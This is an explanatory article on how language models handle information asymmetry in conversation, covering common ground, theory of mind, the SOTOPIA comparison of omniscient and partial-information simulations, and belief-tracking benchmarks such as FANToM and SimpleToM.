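# Information asymmetry in the social interactions of language models, and whether training can address it

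## What is information asymmetry between speakers, and what does handling it require?

Information asymmetry exists when the parties to an interaction hold different information, including about each other's goals and beliefs. Economists use the term for cases such as a used-car seller who knows about faults that the buyer cannot see. Researchers who study conversation use it more broadly. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) applies it to how much access speakers have to one another's mental states and goals, which includes facts such as a customer's budget or a stranger's circle of friends.

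People deal with such gaps all day, mostly without noticing. They guess what a listener already knows, ask about what they cannot guess, and keep some things to themselves. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face the same gaps whenever they talk to a user or to another program. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse with these gaps than when one model wrote every part and could see everyone's information. Whether training can remove that weakness depends partly on what the task demands, much of which philosophers, linguists and psychologists had described before language models existed.

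### Private information and common ground

Private information is what one party knows and the other cannot observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of a pink marble in a speaker's pocket, which is not part of the shared situation until the speaker shows or mentions it. Goals can be private in the same way. In one scenario from *Is this the real life?*, a person is selling an antique chair for $100 and does not know that a visitor hopes to get it for $80.

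Common ground is what both parties know, and know that they both know. Suppose Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know about the visit, but Fred has no reason to expect Barney to understand a remark about it. If Betty had sent one email to both of them, he would.

In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) gave the idea a standard formal definition. A proposition is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Nobody can work through such a list. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in a work also titled *Common Ground*, calculates that the first four lines of the list already contain 30 separate propositions for two people, and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. One solution, which Clark takes from the philosopher David Lewis,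 is to replace the list with a shared basis. For example, Ken and Maggy agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon. Because both took part, the agreement indicates to each of them what the plan is and that the other knows it too.

Speakers can't directly see the common ground. On Stalnaker's simplest account, a speaker takes for granted whatever they *believe* to be common belief, so two speakers will take different things for granted if at least one of them is mistaken. Speakers therefore often check with each other. In an exchange Clark reports, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina replies "Have a car?", Roger confirms, and then she answers no. Nina's question is a grounding act, meaning an utterance that builds or checks common ground. Acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" are also grounding acts, but take less effort. Clark adds that people ground things only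 well enough for current purposes, which is presumably why nobody confirms every sentence.

### Theory of mind, and beliefs about beliefs

A speaker needs theory of mind to guess what a listener knows. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and goals to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an onlooker who sees a woman searching her purse and concludes that she thinks her phone is in there. In the usual test, the false-belief task, Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, someone moves it to a cupboard, and a child has to say where Jill will look. Younger children pick the cupboard, where the toy really is, but most children come to answer correctly during the preschool years. In North American and European studies, children understand that a person can fail to know something before they understand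 that a person can believe something false.

A first-order belief is somebody's belief about the world, as in "Jill thinks the toy is in the drawer". A second-order belief is a belief about somebody's belief. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* uses a story in which Ayla moves some chocolate from a drawer to a toy box, and Murat watches through the window without her noticing. Murat knows where the chocolate is, but Ayla thinks that he thinks it is in the drawer. Children find second-order beliefs harder to understand than first-order ones. In *Mental files theory of mind*, Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) told 129 children aged about three to seven stories in which Max puts an object in one box and doesn't see it moved to another. They asked what Max would say about where the object was (first-order), and whether he would say that he knew where it was (second-order,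 because Max wrongly thinks that he knows). Seventy of the children got at least one first-order question right and every second-order question wrong. Children usually come to understand second-order beliefs about two years after first-order ones.

A question can contain two or more "thinks that" clauses and still need only simple reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move, and saw each other see it, the answer is just where the cake went. Beliefs of every order agree when a fact is common ground, as the cake's location is here, and they differ only when somebody has missed something.

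*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates tests in which a model is an outside observer with the full story from tasks in which it takes part and sees only its own side. The child in the false-belief task is an observer. The experimenter has told the child where the toy is and what Jill missed, and the hard part is setting that extra knowledge aside. A participant in a conversation instead lacks facts that matter and has to find them out.

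### Conversation as a game with hidden information

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, write this situation down as a game for two players. There is a public history, *h*, which contains everything that either player has said so far. Each player *i* also has a private observation, *o*ᵢ, such as a budget or a list of friends. A player's policy, πᵢ, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next utterance *a*, and it works from these two things alone:

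*a* ~ πᵢ( · | *h*, *o*ᵢ )

The new utterance is added to *h*, which both players can see, and the turn passes to the other player. When the conversation ends, each player receives a separate reward. The two rewards may coincide, as when two people look for a mutual friend, or partly conflict, as in a sale.

The formula does not condition on the other player's private observation, *o*₂, so player 1 can learn about *o*₂ during play only through *h*. An author who invents both sides of the dialogue does not have this limit, because they choose every line using *h*, *o*₁ and *o*₂ together. The history *h* works much like the shared basis that Clark describes. Both players have seen each utterance and know that the other has, so it is common ground that Bob said something, even if Alice doubts that it is true.

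Each player therefore has to infer what the other knows, ask for what is missing, tell the other what they need, and withhold what should not be told. Most of these behaviors appear in the roughly 11,000 text chats that He, Balakrishnan and colleagues collected for *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017). They paired up online workers, gave each a private list of 5 to 12 friends with details such as school and employer, and asked them to find the one friend on both lists. A pair succeeded only if both players selected that friend. Telling made up about 30% of the utterances, asking about 18% and answering about 7%. The players also depended on inference, which such a count does not capture. For example, when one player asks whether the other has any friends from Columbia, the other can infer that the asker probably has some.

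People who want the same thing rarely need to withhold information from each other. Withholding matters a great deal in the car sales that Wang and colleagues simulate, where the customer's budget is private, and in the scenarios of Zhou and colleagues, where characters have secrets as well as goals. It also takes some skill, because what a speaker avoids can be as informative as what the speaker says. Speakers sometimes hint at what they don't want to say openly. For example, a driver stopped for speeding might mention being in a hurry and ask whether there is a way to settle things now, which suggests a bribe without explicitly offering one.

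### Sixteen friends each

A small version of the mutual-friend game shows how missing information lengthens a conversation. Alice and Bob are strangers who each have 16 friends, exactly one of whom they share. Alice names her friends in random order, and Bob says whether each is also his friend. The shared friend is equally likely to come up at any of the 16 positions, so Alice names (1 + 2 + … + 16) / 16 = 8.5 friends on average, whereas a writer who sees both friend lists needs only one name.

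Alice can find the shared friend in fewer exchanges by first asking about something other than names. Say her 16 friends work for four companies, four at each. She asks Bob which employers occur in his list, and his answer includes two of her four companies. The shared friend has the same employer on both lists, so she can rule out everyone at the other two companies. That leaves 8 candidates, which take 4.5 names on average to go through. If the question counts as one exchange and each name as another, the expected total falls from 8.5 to 5.5. A second question that halved the list again, perhaps about hobbies, would lower it to 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. A third halving would leave the total unchanged (3 + 1.5), and a fourth would raise it slightly (4 + 1).

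The question she asks also matters. Suppose she asks "do you know anyone at Sony?" instead. A "no" removes four candidates, but a "yes" removes none, because Bob's acquaintance at Sony may be someone Alice has never met, while the friend they share works somewhere else. If Alice knew that exactly two of her four companies occur in Bob's list, with every pair equally likely, a "yes" would raise the chance that the shared friend is at Sony from one in four to one in two, but she would still have four Sony people to choose between. A player who announces a match after hearing "yes" has mistaken a fact about Bob's list for a fact about both lists.

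Alice could recite all 16 names, but designers of the game tend to rule this out, and the instructions in *Is this the real life?* tell each character not to simply list names. In the example there, Donovan and Benjamin have five friends each and one in common, Jacob, who likes shooting sports and works at Maxim Integrated. Four of Donovan's friends work at that company, but Jacob is the only one who shoots. Three of Benjamin's friends shoot, but only Jacob works there. If Benjamin lists his friends' hobbies, Donovan can pick out Jacob, whereas a list of their employers would leave him with four candidates. Benjamin could identify Jacob from a list of Donovan's friends' employers, but a list of their hobbies would leave him with three candidates.

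Donovan cannot see any of this in advance, but he can see that most of his own friends share an employer. Telling Benjamin this is more useful than asking about employers, since one short sentence would rule out nearly everyone on Benjamin's list. The workers in the study by He and colleagues seem to have discovered this themselves. They tended to open with details that varied little among their own friends, saying, for example, "all my friends like morning". Language models now play the same game. *BEDA* (2025), for example, has two models play it with separate lists and a limit of 20 turns.

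### What a language model has to work with

Developers make a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate examples of good responses. Preference optimisation trains it towards replies that people, or a judge model standing in for them, prefer. In the direct version, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, each training item consists of a question, a preferred reply and a less-preferred one, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, a reward function scores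 them, and training strengthens those that scored above the group's average. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning overlap, since one common way to optimise for human preferences is to train a second model to predict them and use its scores as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human-feedback training in production as a continuing process, in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

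In ordinary use, a trained model can draw on only the general knowledge in its parameters and the text in its context. The context is the text that the model receives with each request, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes that the surrounding software adds. For a model that plays one side of the mutual-friend game, the context is *h* plus its own *o*ᵢ. The prompt for Donovan lists his five friends and gives Benjamin's goal as "Unknown".

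General knowledge is of limited help here. Clark distinguishes communal common ground, which people share because they belong to the same profession, town or language community, from personal common ground, which two people build through shared experiences. A model's training covers much of what communities know. Clark still doubts that this gives a chatbot much communal common ground, because it belongs to no community except speakers of its language, and a nuclear physicist talking to it has to wonder whether it can discuss leptons. A model has to get personal common ground from the context, along with any knowledge of what a particular user wants or already knows. Much pretraining text also comes from authors who knew what all their characters were thinking, which is one suspected reason models handle information asymmetry poorly.

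## What did the comparison of all-knowing and partly informed simulations find?

Researchers who simulate people with language models can have one model write a whole dialogue, or they can give each character to a separate model that knows only that character's side. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou et al., EMNLP 2024) compared the two approaches and found that characters came closer to their goals when one model wrote every part. When the researchers trained a model on dialogues written this way, it barely improved at a task that depends on finding out what the other person knows. The scores come from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, 2023 models that are far weaker than current ones, but later researchers still use the study's design and its names for the modes.

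### SOTOPIA and the goal score

The experiment took place in a text-based role-play environment with 40 characters and 90 scenarios, described in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Each character has an occupation, a personality, a way of making decisions and a secret. Donovan, the software developer from the mutual-friend example, secretly releases classified government information online. In each scenario, both characters know the setting, but neither can see the other's goal. In the sale of the antique chair, for example, the buyer doesn't know that the seller's goal is to get $90. The characters' relationship determines what else they know about each other. Friends, relatives and partners see everything in each other's profiles except secrets, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing.

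The characters take turns, up to a limit of 20. On each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, do nothing, or leave, which ends the episode. A judge then rates each character on seven scales. The most important is the goal score (0 to 10), which measures how far the character achieved its private goal. The others include believability, money and whether the character kept its secrets.

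The judge is usually GPT-4. To test whether it could replace human raters, the researchers also had people score 200 episodes. When models played the characters, GPT-4's goal scores correlated with the human scores at 0.71, but its scores for keeping secrets correlated at only 0.22. When the two disagreed, GPT-4 tended to give the higher score.

### Three ways to produce the same conversation

In SCRIPT mode, an omniscient simulation, one model receives both characters' profiles and goals and writes the entire dialogue in one go. In AGENTS mode, a partial-information simulation, two separate model calls play the characters turn by turn, and neither is given the other character's goal. AGENTS mode costs more because the software has to send the growing dialogue back to the model at every turn, as *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) points out.

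SCRIPT and AGENTS differ in more than information, because in SCRIPT mode a single model also plans the whole conversation in advance and decides what both characters will agree to. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third mode, MINDREADERS, in which two models take turns as in AGENTS mode but each can read the other's goal. If MINDREADERS scores as high as SCRIPT, the missing information explains why AGENTS does worse. A lower score would mean that having a single author also matters.

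The prompts in the study's appendix complicate this a little. In the MINDREADERS example, Donovan's prompt contains Benjamin's goal and friend list, but also a statement that nobody else can see Donovan's goal. Both players therefore know the goals, but the goals are not common ground. This hardly matters in the friend search, where Donovan can find Jacob by comparing the lists. It could matter in a sale, since a buyer who thinks his limit is secret may bargain differently from one who knows that the seller has read it. In the AGENTS example, Donovan's prompt includes Benjamin's background and even his secret, although the two are strangers, and leaves out only Benjamin's goal and friend list. If all the prompts looked like this, the study tested the effect of hiding goals (and the facts attached to them) rather than biographies.

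The researchers ran 450 simulations for each model and mode, with five pairs of characters in each of the 90 scenarios, and GPT-4 scored them. The average goal scores were as follows.

| Mode | What the model sees | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS | its own character's goal | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| MINDREADERS | both goals, but it plays one character | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| SCRIPT | both goals, and it writes both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |

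Both modes with full information scored significantly higher than AGENTS. How much of the gap between AGENTS and SCRIPT comes from information seems to depend on the model. Letting the players read each other's goals closed about nine tenths of the gap for Mixtral, but only a third for GPT-3.5.

### Searching for a friend and selling a chair

These averages mix very different tasks, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at one purely cooperative task, the mutual-friend game, and one competitive task, a sale based on listings from the classified-ads website Craigslist. In the sale, the buyer and seller each had a target price.

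In the friend search, MINDREADERS scored about as high as SCRIPT, and both scored well above AGENTS. MINDREADERS and AGENTS use the same models and the same turn-taking, so access to the other player's information accounts for the difference. The AGENTS players may have asked unhelpful questions, drawn the wrong conclusions from the answers or given up too early. The comparison does not show which of these happened, because players who can read both lists don't need to question each other.

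In bargaining, however, MINDREADERS scored significantly below SCRIPT, so knowing the other side's goal was not enough to match SCRIPT. This makes sense because a buyer who knows the seller's target still has to get the seller to agree, whereas a scriptwriter can have the seller accept. Characters in SCRIPT mode nearly always reached a deal, while those in AGENTS mode tended to leave once a deal looked unlikely.

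Models of that period also bargained poorly for reasons unrelated to hidden information. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou and colleagues describe a GPT-4 buyer with a target price of $454 that sometimes opened by offering $454, so any further haggling took the price above its target. Human buyers opened at $400 and often settled below $454. A buyer doesn't need to know what the seller is thinking to see that the first offer should be below the target.

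### Which dialogues sounded natural

The researchers also asked graduate students to read pairs of dialogues, one from each mode, and choose the one that sounded more like two people talking. With 30 judgments for each comparison, the students clearly preferred SCRIPT to AGENTS, whose characters were long-winded and repeated themselves. In one scenario, two friends are on a road trip and the driver, Naomi, wants Lena to take over. The SCRIPT version opens with Naomi yawning and Lena noticing. In the AGENTS version, where separate models play the two women, Naomi opens by explaining that she has driven for five hours straight, is getting tired and would like to switch.

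Hidden information doesn't seem to cause this wordiness. MINDREADERS dialogues were about as wordy as AGENTS dialogues, at about 28 words per turn for GPT-3.5 and 32 for Mixtral, even though the MINDREADERS characters could see each other's goals. In the earlier SOTOPIA experiments, people used 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 used 45.5, partly because GPT-4 kept restating what its partner had said before replying. The SOTOPIA researchers suspected that training on human feedback had made it overly helpful. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem with prompts that asked for short, casual replies and gave examples. This almost always worked for GPT-4 but was not reliable for other models.

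Another possible cause is that a player who writes one turn at a time has no plan for the conversation. *Wizard of Shopping* (2025) compared the two methods for dialogues between shoppers and sellers, using GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Human judges consistently rated the single-writer versions higher. The study attributes this to planning, because the single writer had a plan for both sides and contradicted itself less, while the separate agents could plan only their next utterance. Any comparison of SCRIPT with AGENTS therefore includes the effect of planning as well as the effect of full information.

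### Training on the scripts

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could learn social skills from the scripts, since these scored higher and read better. They wrote 269 new scenarios with five pairs of characters each and had GPT-3.5 write the dialogues in SCRIPT mode, which produced 1,252 usable episodes. They then split the episodes into single turns and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to produce each line from the setting, the speaker's own goal and the conversation so far. The model was given only the information a player in AGENTS mode would have, but it was trained to imitate lines written with full information about both characters.

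Fine-tuning raised the model's average goal score in AGENTS mode from 6.95 to 7.93, closing about two thirds of the gap with SCRIPT. Its turns shrank to 15 words, and the students no longer showed a significant preference for SCRIPT (p = 0.07). With so few judgments, the test could easily have missed a moderate preference, but the style had clearly changed a great deal.

According to the study's text, almost none of the improvement came from the friend search. The appendix table for the two tasks contradicts this: it gives the fine-tuned model 9.78 for the friend search, well above SCRIPT. The numbers are probably in the wrong cells. Read in sequence, with three for the friend search followed by three for the sale, they match the text and put the large financial gains under the sale, where one would expect them. On this reading, fine-tuning raised the friend search score from 5.86 to 6.00,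 compared with SCRIPT's 9.78, and the sale score from 2.73 to 7.60, compared with SCRIPT's 7.75.

The improvement in the sale seems to come mainly from closing more deals. Buyer and seller agreed in 94% of the SCRIPT dialogues, 30% of the AGENTS dialogues, and 93% of the dialogues after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had probably picked up the scripts' agreeable manner rather than any skill at negotiating. The reconstructed scores support this conclusion. If the average scores for closed and failed deals each stayed the same after fine-tuning, a closed deal was worth about 8 points and a failed one less than half a point. The goal score for this task would then be little more than a count of deals.

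For the friend search, the researchers measured how far into the conversation the shared friend's name first came up, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The average was 0.13 in SCRIPT mode and 0.39 in AGENTS mode, or roughly the third and eighth turns of a 20-turn conversation. A player who names one of five friends at random has a one in five chance of picking the shared friend. In the SCRIPT example, Donovan exchanges a few pleasantries and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, the shared friend. The name also tended to come up early in MINDREADERS mode, which is consistent with the speaker using the other player's list.

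The fine-tuned model copied this move of naming a friend, which a scriptwriter who sees both lists can use to give the answer, but which is a guess for a player who sees only one. In the published example, the model's Donovan character asks about Chris, describes him when Benjamin is unsure, and then tries Demetrius.

The position of the first mention is only a rough measure of leaked information. In the AGENTS example, Benjamin asks about all five of his friends in one turn. This identifies Jacob as the mutual friend and brings up his name early without any leak, but it ignores the instruction not to simply list names. Some of the early mentions in AGENTS mode presumably arose this way, so the true difference between the modes may be larger than the averages suggest.

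### The judge, the prompts and the price of walking away

The general finding depends on GPT-4's goal scores, which, with a correlation of 0.71, could still favor one style of dialogue over another. This matters more for the overall averages than for the friend search, where players either find the friend or don't. GPT-4 also judged whether each sale ended in a deal, but that is much simpler than judging how far someone achieved a goal.

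It is less clear that a sale that ends without a deal is a failure. When the seller wants $90 and the buyer wants to pay $80, no price gives both what they asked for. They might both be content with $85, or the seller might do better to wait for another buyer. The scenario doesn't specify what either side loses without a deal, so we can't tell how many of the 70% of AGENTS sales that fell through should have succeeded, or how many of the SCRIPT deals a sensible person would have refused. A better measure than the number of deals would be how much each side gained compared with having no deal.

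The prompts may also explain some of the gap between 30% and 94%. In AGENTS mode, the prompt tells each character that it may leave if it is uncomfortable, bored or out of patience, while the SCRIPT prompt only lists leaving among the possible actions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might change the results, but they expect the difficulty with hidden information to persist. AGENTS scores also depend partly on how the conversation is set up. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested two models with an alternative to the usual exchange of user and assistant messages, based on how models use software tools. Both models achieved more of their social goals, and buyers negotiated better margins.

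The fine-tuning experiment involved one model and one pass through a fairly small set of scripts. The training was strong enough to triple the number of deals and roughly halve the length of turns. But the experiment had no comparison model trained on an equal number of successful partial-information dialogues, so it can't separate the harm done by all-knowing scripts from the possibility that 1,252 dialogues of any kind are too few to teach GPT-3.5 how to search. It therefore doesn't show that imitation can never help, and later training experiments in SOTOPIA use other kinds of data and rewards.

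### Newer models

Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating this comparison in *Resonant Minds*. They ran GPT-4o on the same 90 scenarios with 50 new characters, but had no MINDREADERS mode. Their model judge gave SCRIPT a goal score of 8.87 and AGENTS 6.54, a wider gap than for GPT-3.5. SCRIPT was also worse at keeping secrets. In one dialogue, Chen tells Kai that family comes first, although Kai has mentioned only "a personal situation".

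However, Shangguan and colleagues asked 22 people to rate a sample of the dialogues, and they saw almost no difference in how well the characters achieved their goals, giving SCRIPT 3.82 out of 5 and AGENTS 3.76. They still preferred SCRIPT overall, choosing it 40.5% of the time against 23.5% for AGENTS, with the remaining votes going to the researchers' own system. The similar goal scores give reason to doubt the size of the gap that model judges report. They are weaker evidence against the friend search result, because the sample covered bargaining, choosing a film and a dormitory dispute, none of which has a single hidden fact that settles the outcome.

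GPT-4o is now an old model. In *Social World Models*, Zhou and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones on SOTOPIA-hard, 20 tasks that the original researchers picked because they were difficult for GPT-4. With GPT-4o as the partner, GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.52. In the original experiments, people scored 6.15 on these tasks when they played each other, and GPT-4 scored 4.85 when it played people. Because the partners differed, GPT-4.1's score doesn't establish that it does as well as people. Zhou and colleagues also didn't run a SCRIPT version, so it's unclear how much of the remaining difficulty comes from hidden information.

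*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a counselling study from late 2026, compared real peer-support chats with dialogues written by a single model and dialogues between two agents. The patient ended in a positive mood in 67.3% of the real chats, 60.8% of the single-writer dialogues and only 19.5% of the two-agent ones. In 43.7% of the two-agent dialogues, the patient's mood never switched between positive and negative. As in SOTOPIA, the single-writer dialogues ended well far more often than the two-agent ones, although the two sets also differed in length and the study measured the patient's mood rather than a goal score.

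The single writer's dialogues were less lifelike from one turn to the next. Gong and colleagues measured how much the counsellor's behavior at each turn helps predict the patient's next emotional state, beyond what the patient's current state already predicts. Both kinds of generated dialogue fell well short of the real chats. In some single-writer collections, counsellor and patient appeared to respond to each other, but the researchers attributed this to the same model writing both the counsellor's move and the patient's reaction. Prompting the single writer for more responsive turns closed less than 15% of the gap with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scripts by recent models can therefore read well but still poorly reflect how two people adjust to each other.

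### What the researchers recommended

Readers often cannot tell which mode a simulation used, so Zhou and colleagues ask anyone who publishes one to state the mode and the reason for choosing it. They had to search the code of Joon Sung Park and colleagues' well-known 2023 simulation of a small town of AI characters to discover that an early version wrote conversations in much the same way as SCRIPT mode. They propose a one-page "simulation card" that records, among other things, how many models took part, what each could see, what the simulation is for and how its makers measured success.

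They also suggest several remedies for the weakness itself, without testing them. Developers could select training dialogues more carefully, so that models cannot learn tricks that depend on seeing both sides. Models could keep a written log of the common ground as they talk, or pause now and then to write down an estimate of their partner's beliefs and goals. Developers could also give models limited access to their partner's true mental state, as a substitute for the human ability to infer it.

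## Can current models tell who knows what, and do they use it?

A player in the friend search can fail by misjudging what the other player knows, by judging it correctly but ignoring it, or by not asking for information it needs. The comparison of SCRIPT and AGENTS modes could not separate these failures. Other researchers have tested the underlying abilities more or less separately. The easiest to test is judging who knows what, because the model only has to read a conversation it takes no part in and answer questions about it.

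### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

FANToM, a test that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, measures belief tracking, which means following who knows or believes what as events unfold. It uses small talk among several people. Typically, someone leaves, the others discuss something new, and the absent person returns. The model reads the whole transcript, including what that person missed, then answers questions about what a participant believes, who could answer a particular factual question, and who has access to a particular fact.

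All the questions on a scenario depend on who was present at each point, so a reader who tracks this should get every one right. The strictest FANToM score therefore counts a scenario as passed only if the model answers all of its questions about beliefs and knowledge correctly. Even a model that got 94% of the questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only about 69% of scenarios with six questions each. Graduate students, who did about equally well on every type of question, passed 87.5%. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, passed 12.3%.

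A re-run in 2026 used 174 of the test's 870 sets of questions, chosen to preserve the original mix. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed more than 60%. The sampling error is about seven points either way, so chance does not explain the 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and people. The comparison with 2023 is rougher because the re-run used a language model to grade the answers, while the original used string matching and similarity measures. The newer models were much better at choosing between two stated versions of one person's belief than at listing everyone who knew something, which requires checking each participant without being prompted to.

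In some errors, models assumed that latecomers knew things they had missed. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story, apparently because Josue had told it to "the group". In other errors, models were too cautious. In a conversation about overcoming challenges, Cash hears Jada praise Tatianna for turning a challenge into an opportunity. This should have been enough to establish what Cash knew, but GPT-5.5 required someone to state it explicitly. Models often left people off their lists for this reason.

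A few of the questions are flawed. In one scenario, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she wasn't there. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena. The question is about Collin's belief, so the model's answer looks better. A reader of the results objected that some apparent failures may come from a different but defensible reading of who the participants are. The person who re-ran the test agreed, and suggested that graders look at a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The objection doesn't apply to the answer about Nathaniel, whom nobody mistakes for anyone else, but it does mean that the true gap between models and people may be smaller than 20 points.

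### What newer models still get wrong

Some models released since then still assume that characters know facts they missed. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) scores models separately on understanding a scene, working out who had access to which evidence, and inferring what a character believes. In one set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.0% on the scene but only 71.2% on beliefs. Its score on beliefs rose to 92.3% when the prompt included who had access to what, so it seems to have had more trouble working out access than inferring beliefs from it. The model was wrong in 35.7% of the cases where a character had received no new evidence and should have kept its old belief, but in only 7.6% of those where the character had learned something. Other current models did much better on beliefs, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 94.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.4%.

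Models can also lose track of what a character used to believe once the character learns something new. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) generated conversations in which somebody changes their mind at a known point. For example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager mentions that it needs 24 hours' notice. The six models they tested were fairly good at identifying what Alex believes now, but much worse at recalling what he believed before. These were older or smaller models, the largest being Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral Large, and stronger ones may have less trouble. But the errors resemble those of Claude Opus 5.5, because in both cases the latest fact in the text displaces an earlier belief that still matters.

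Models also confuse what they alone know with what everyone knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a word-matching game in which most models did this, although Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly succeeded.

### From a belief to a prediction

A model that can state what someone knows may still fail at applied theory of mind, which means using an inference about someone's mental state to predict, judge or choose an action. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

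The researchers later added newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a selection, with guessing at 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The correct answer to the last question is always that the action was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, so it blamed about 85% of the characters for ignoring something they had no way of knowing. A model that didn't understand the question would have scored near 50%. GPT-4o seems to have judged Mary by its own knowledge of the mold.

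"Reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, since buying moldy chips is a bad idea even if Mary can't be blamed for it. A model that takes "reasonable" to mean "a good idea" will lose points even if it understands Mary's situation. The prediction question doesn't have this problem, and the models did badly on it too. The awareness scores in the first column have a more serious weakness. Every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact, so a model that always answers "no" gets full marks on awareness. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness and 22.1% on prediction. High awareness scores may therefore come partly from a shortcut, meaning a surface rule that gives the right answer without the intended reasoning.

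Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped a lot. With this reminder in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on prediction and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on prediction but only 42.2% on judgment. Asking the models to think step by step helped less, because they often reasoned about the wrong things. In one story, Emily's neighbor sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned about the danger of the snake and concluded that the neighbor would call animal control, without considering that the neighbor could not see the snake.

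The reminder's effect suggests that models can often infer an action from a belief but don't take the belief into account unprompted. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared this explanation with the alternative that models lack some of the necessary reasoning. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on prediction. A reminder raised the prediction score to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question and its answer brought it to 69.7%. These results only partly support the first explanation. When the model instead saw an answered question as an example, its prediction score rose to 66.0%, but its judgment score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues also point out that such help may add knowledge the model lacked, and that a failure to improve doesn't prove a model incapable.

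Current models show a smaller version of the same gap between inferring beliefs and acting on them. In one set of tasks from *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.4% of beliefs right but only 86.2% of the resulting decisions. When the prompt included the character's belief, Gemini, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all made the right decision every time. Claude did better on decisions (87.6%) than on the beliefs behind them, so a correct decision doesn't prove that a model has the belief right. In a second set of tasks, which required a plan, Claude scored 100% on beliefs but 68.9% on plans, while Gemini's plans were all correct.

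### Predicting the next turn of a conversation

The stories in SimpleToM are short and artificial, whereas *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and appeals for charity. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how far the speaker trusts the other person. In the second, the model sees only such a description and picks which of four continuations fits it. GPT-5 got about 95% right on the first task but only about 16% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3 Pro got about 83% on the second task, but most of the other 12 models scored around chance or below.

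A professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 forecasting questions in a sample, so at least these could be answered. An expert co-author scored 80%, the same as Gemini. However, the researchers had discarded nearly half the forecasting questions because the people checking them disagreed too often.

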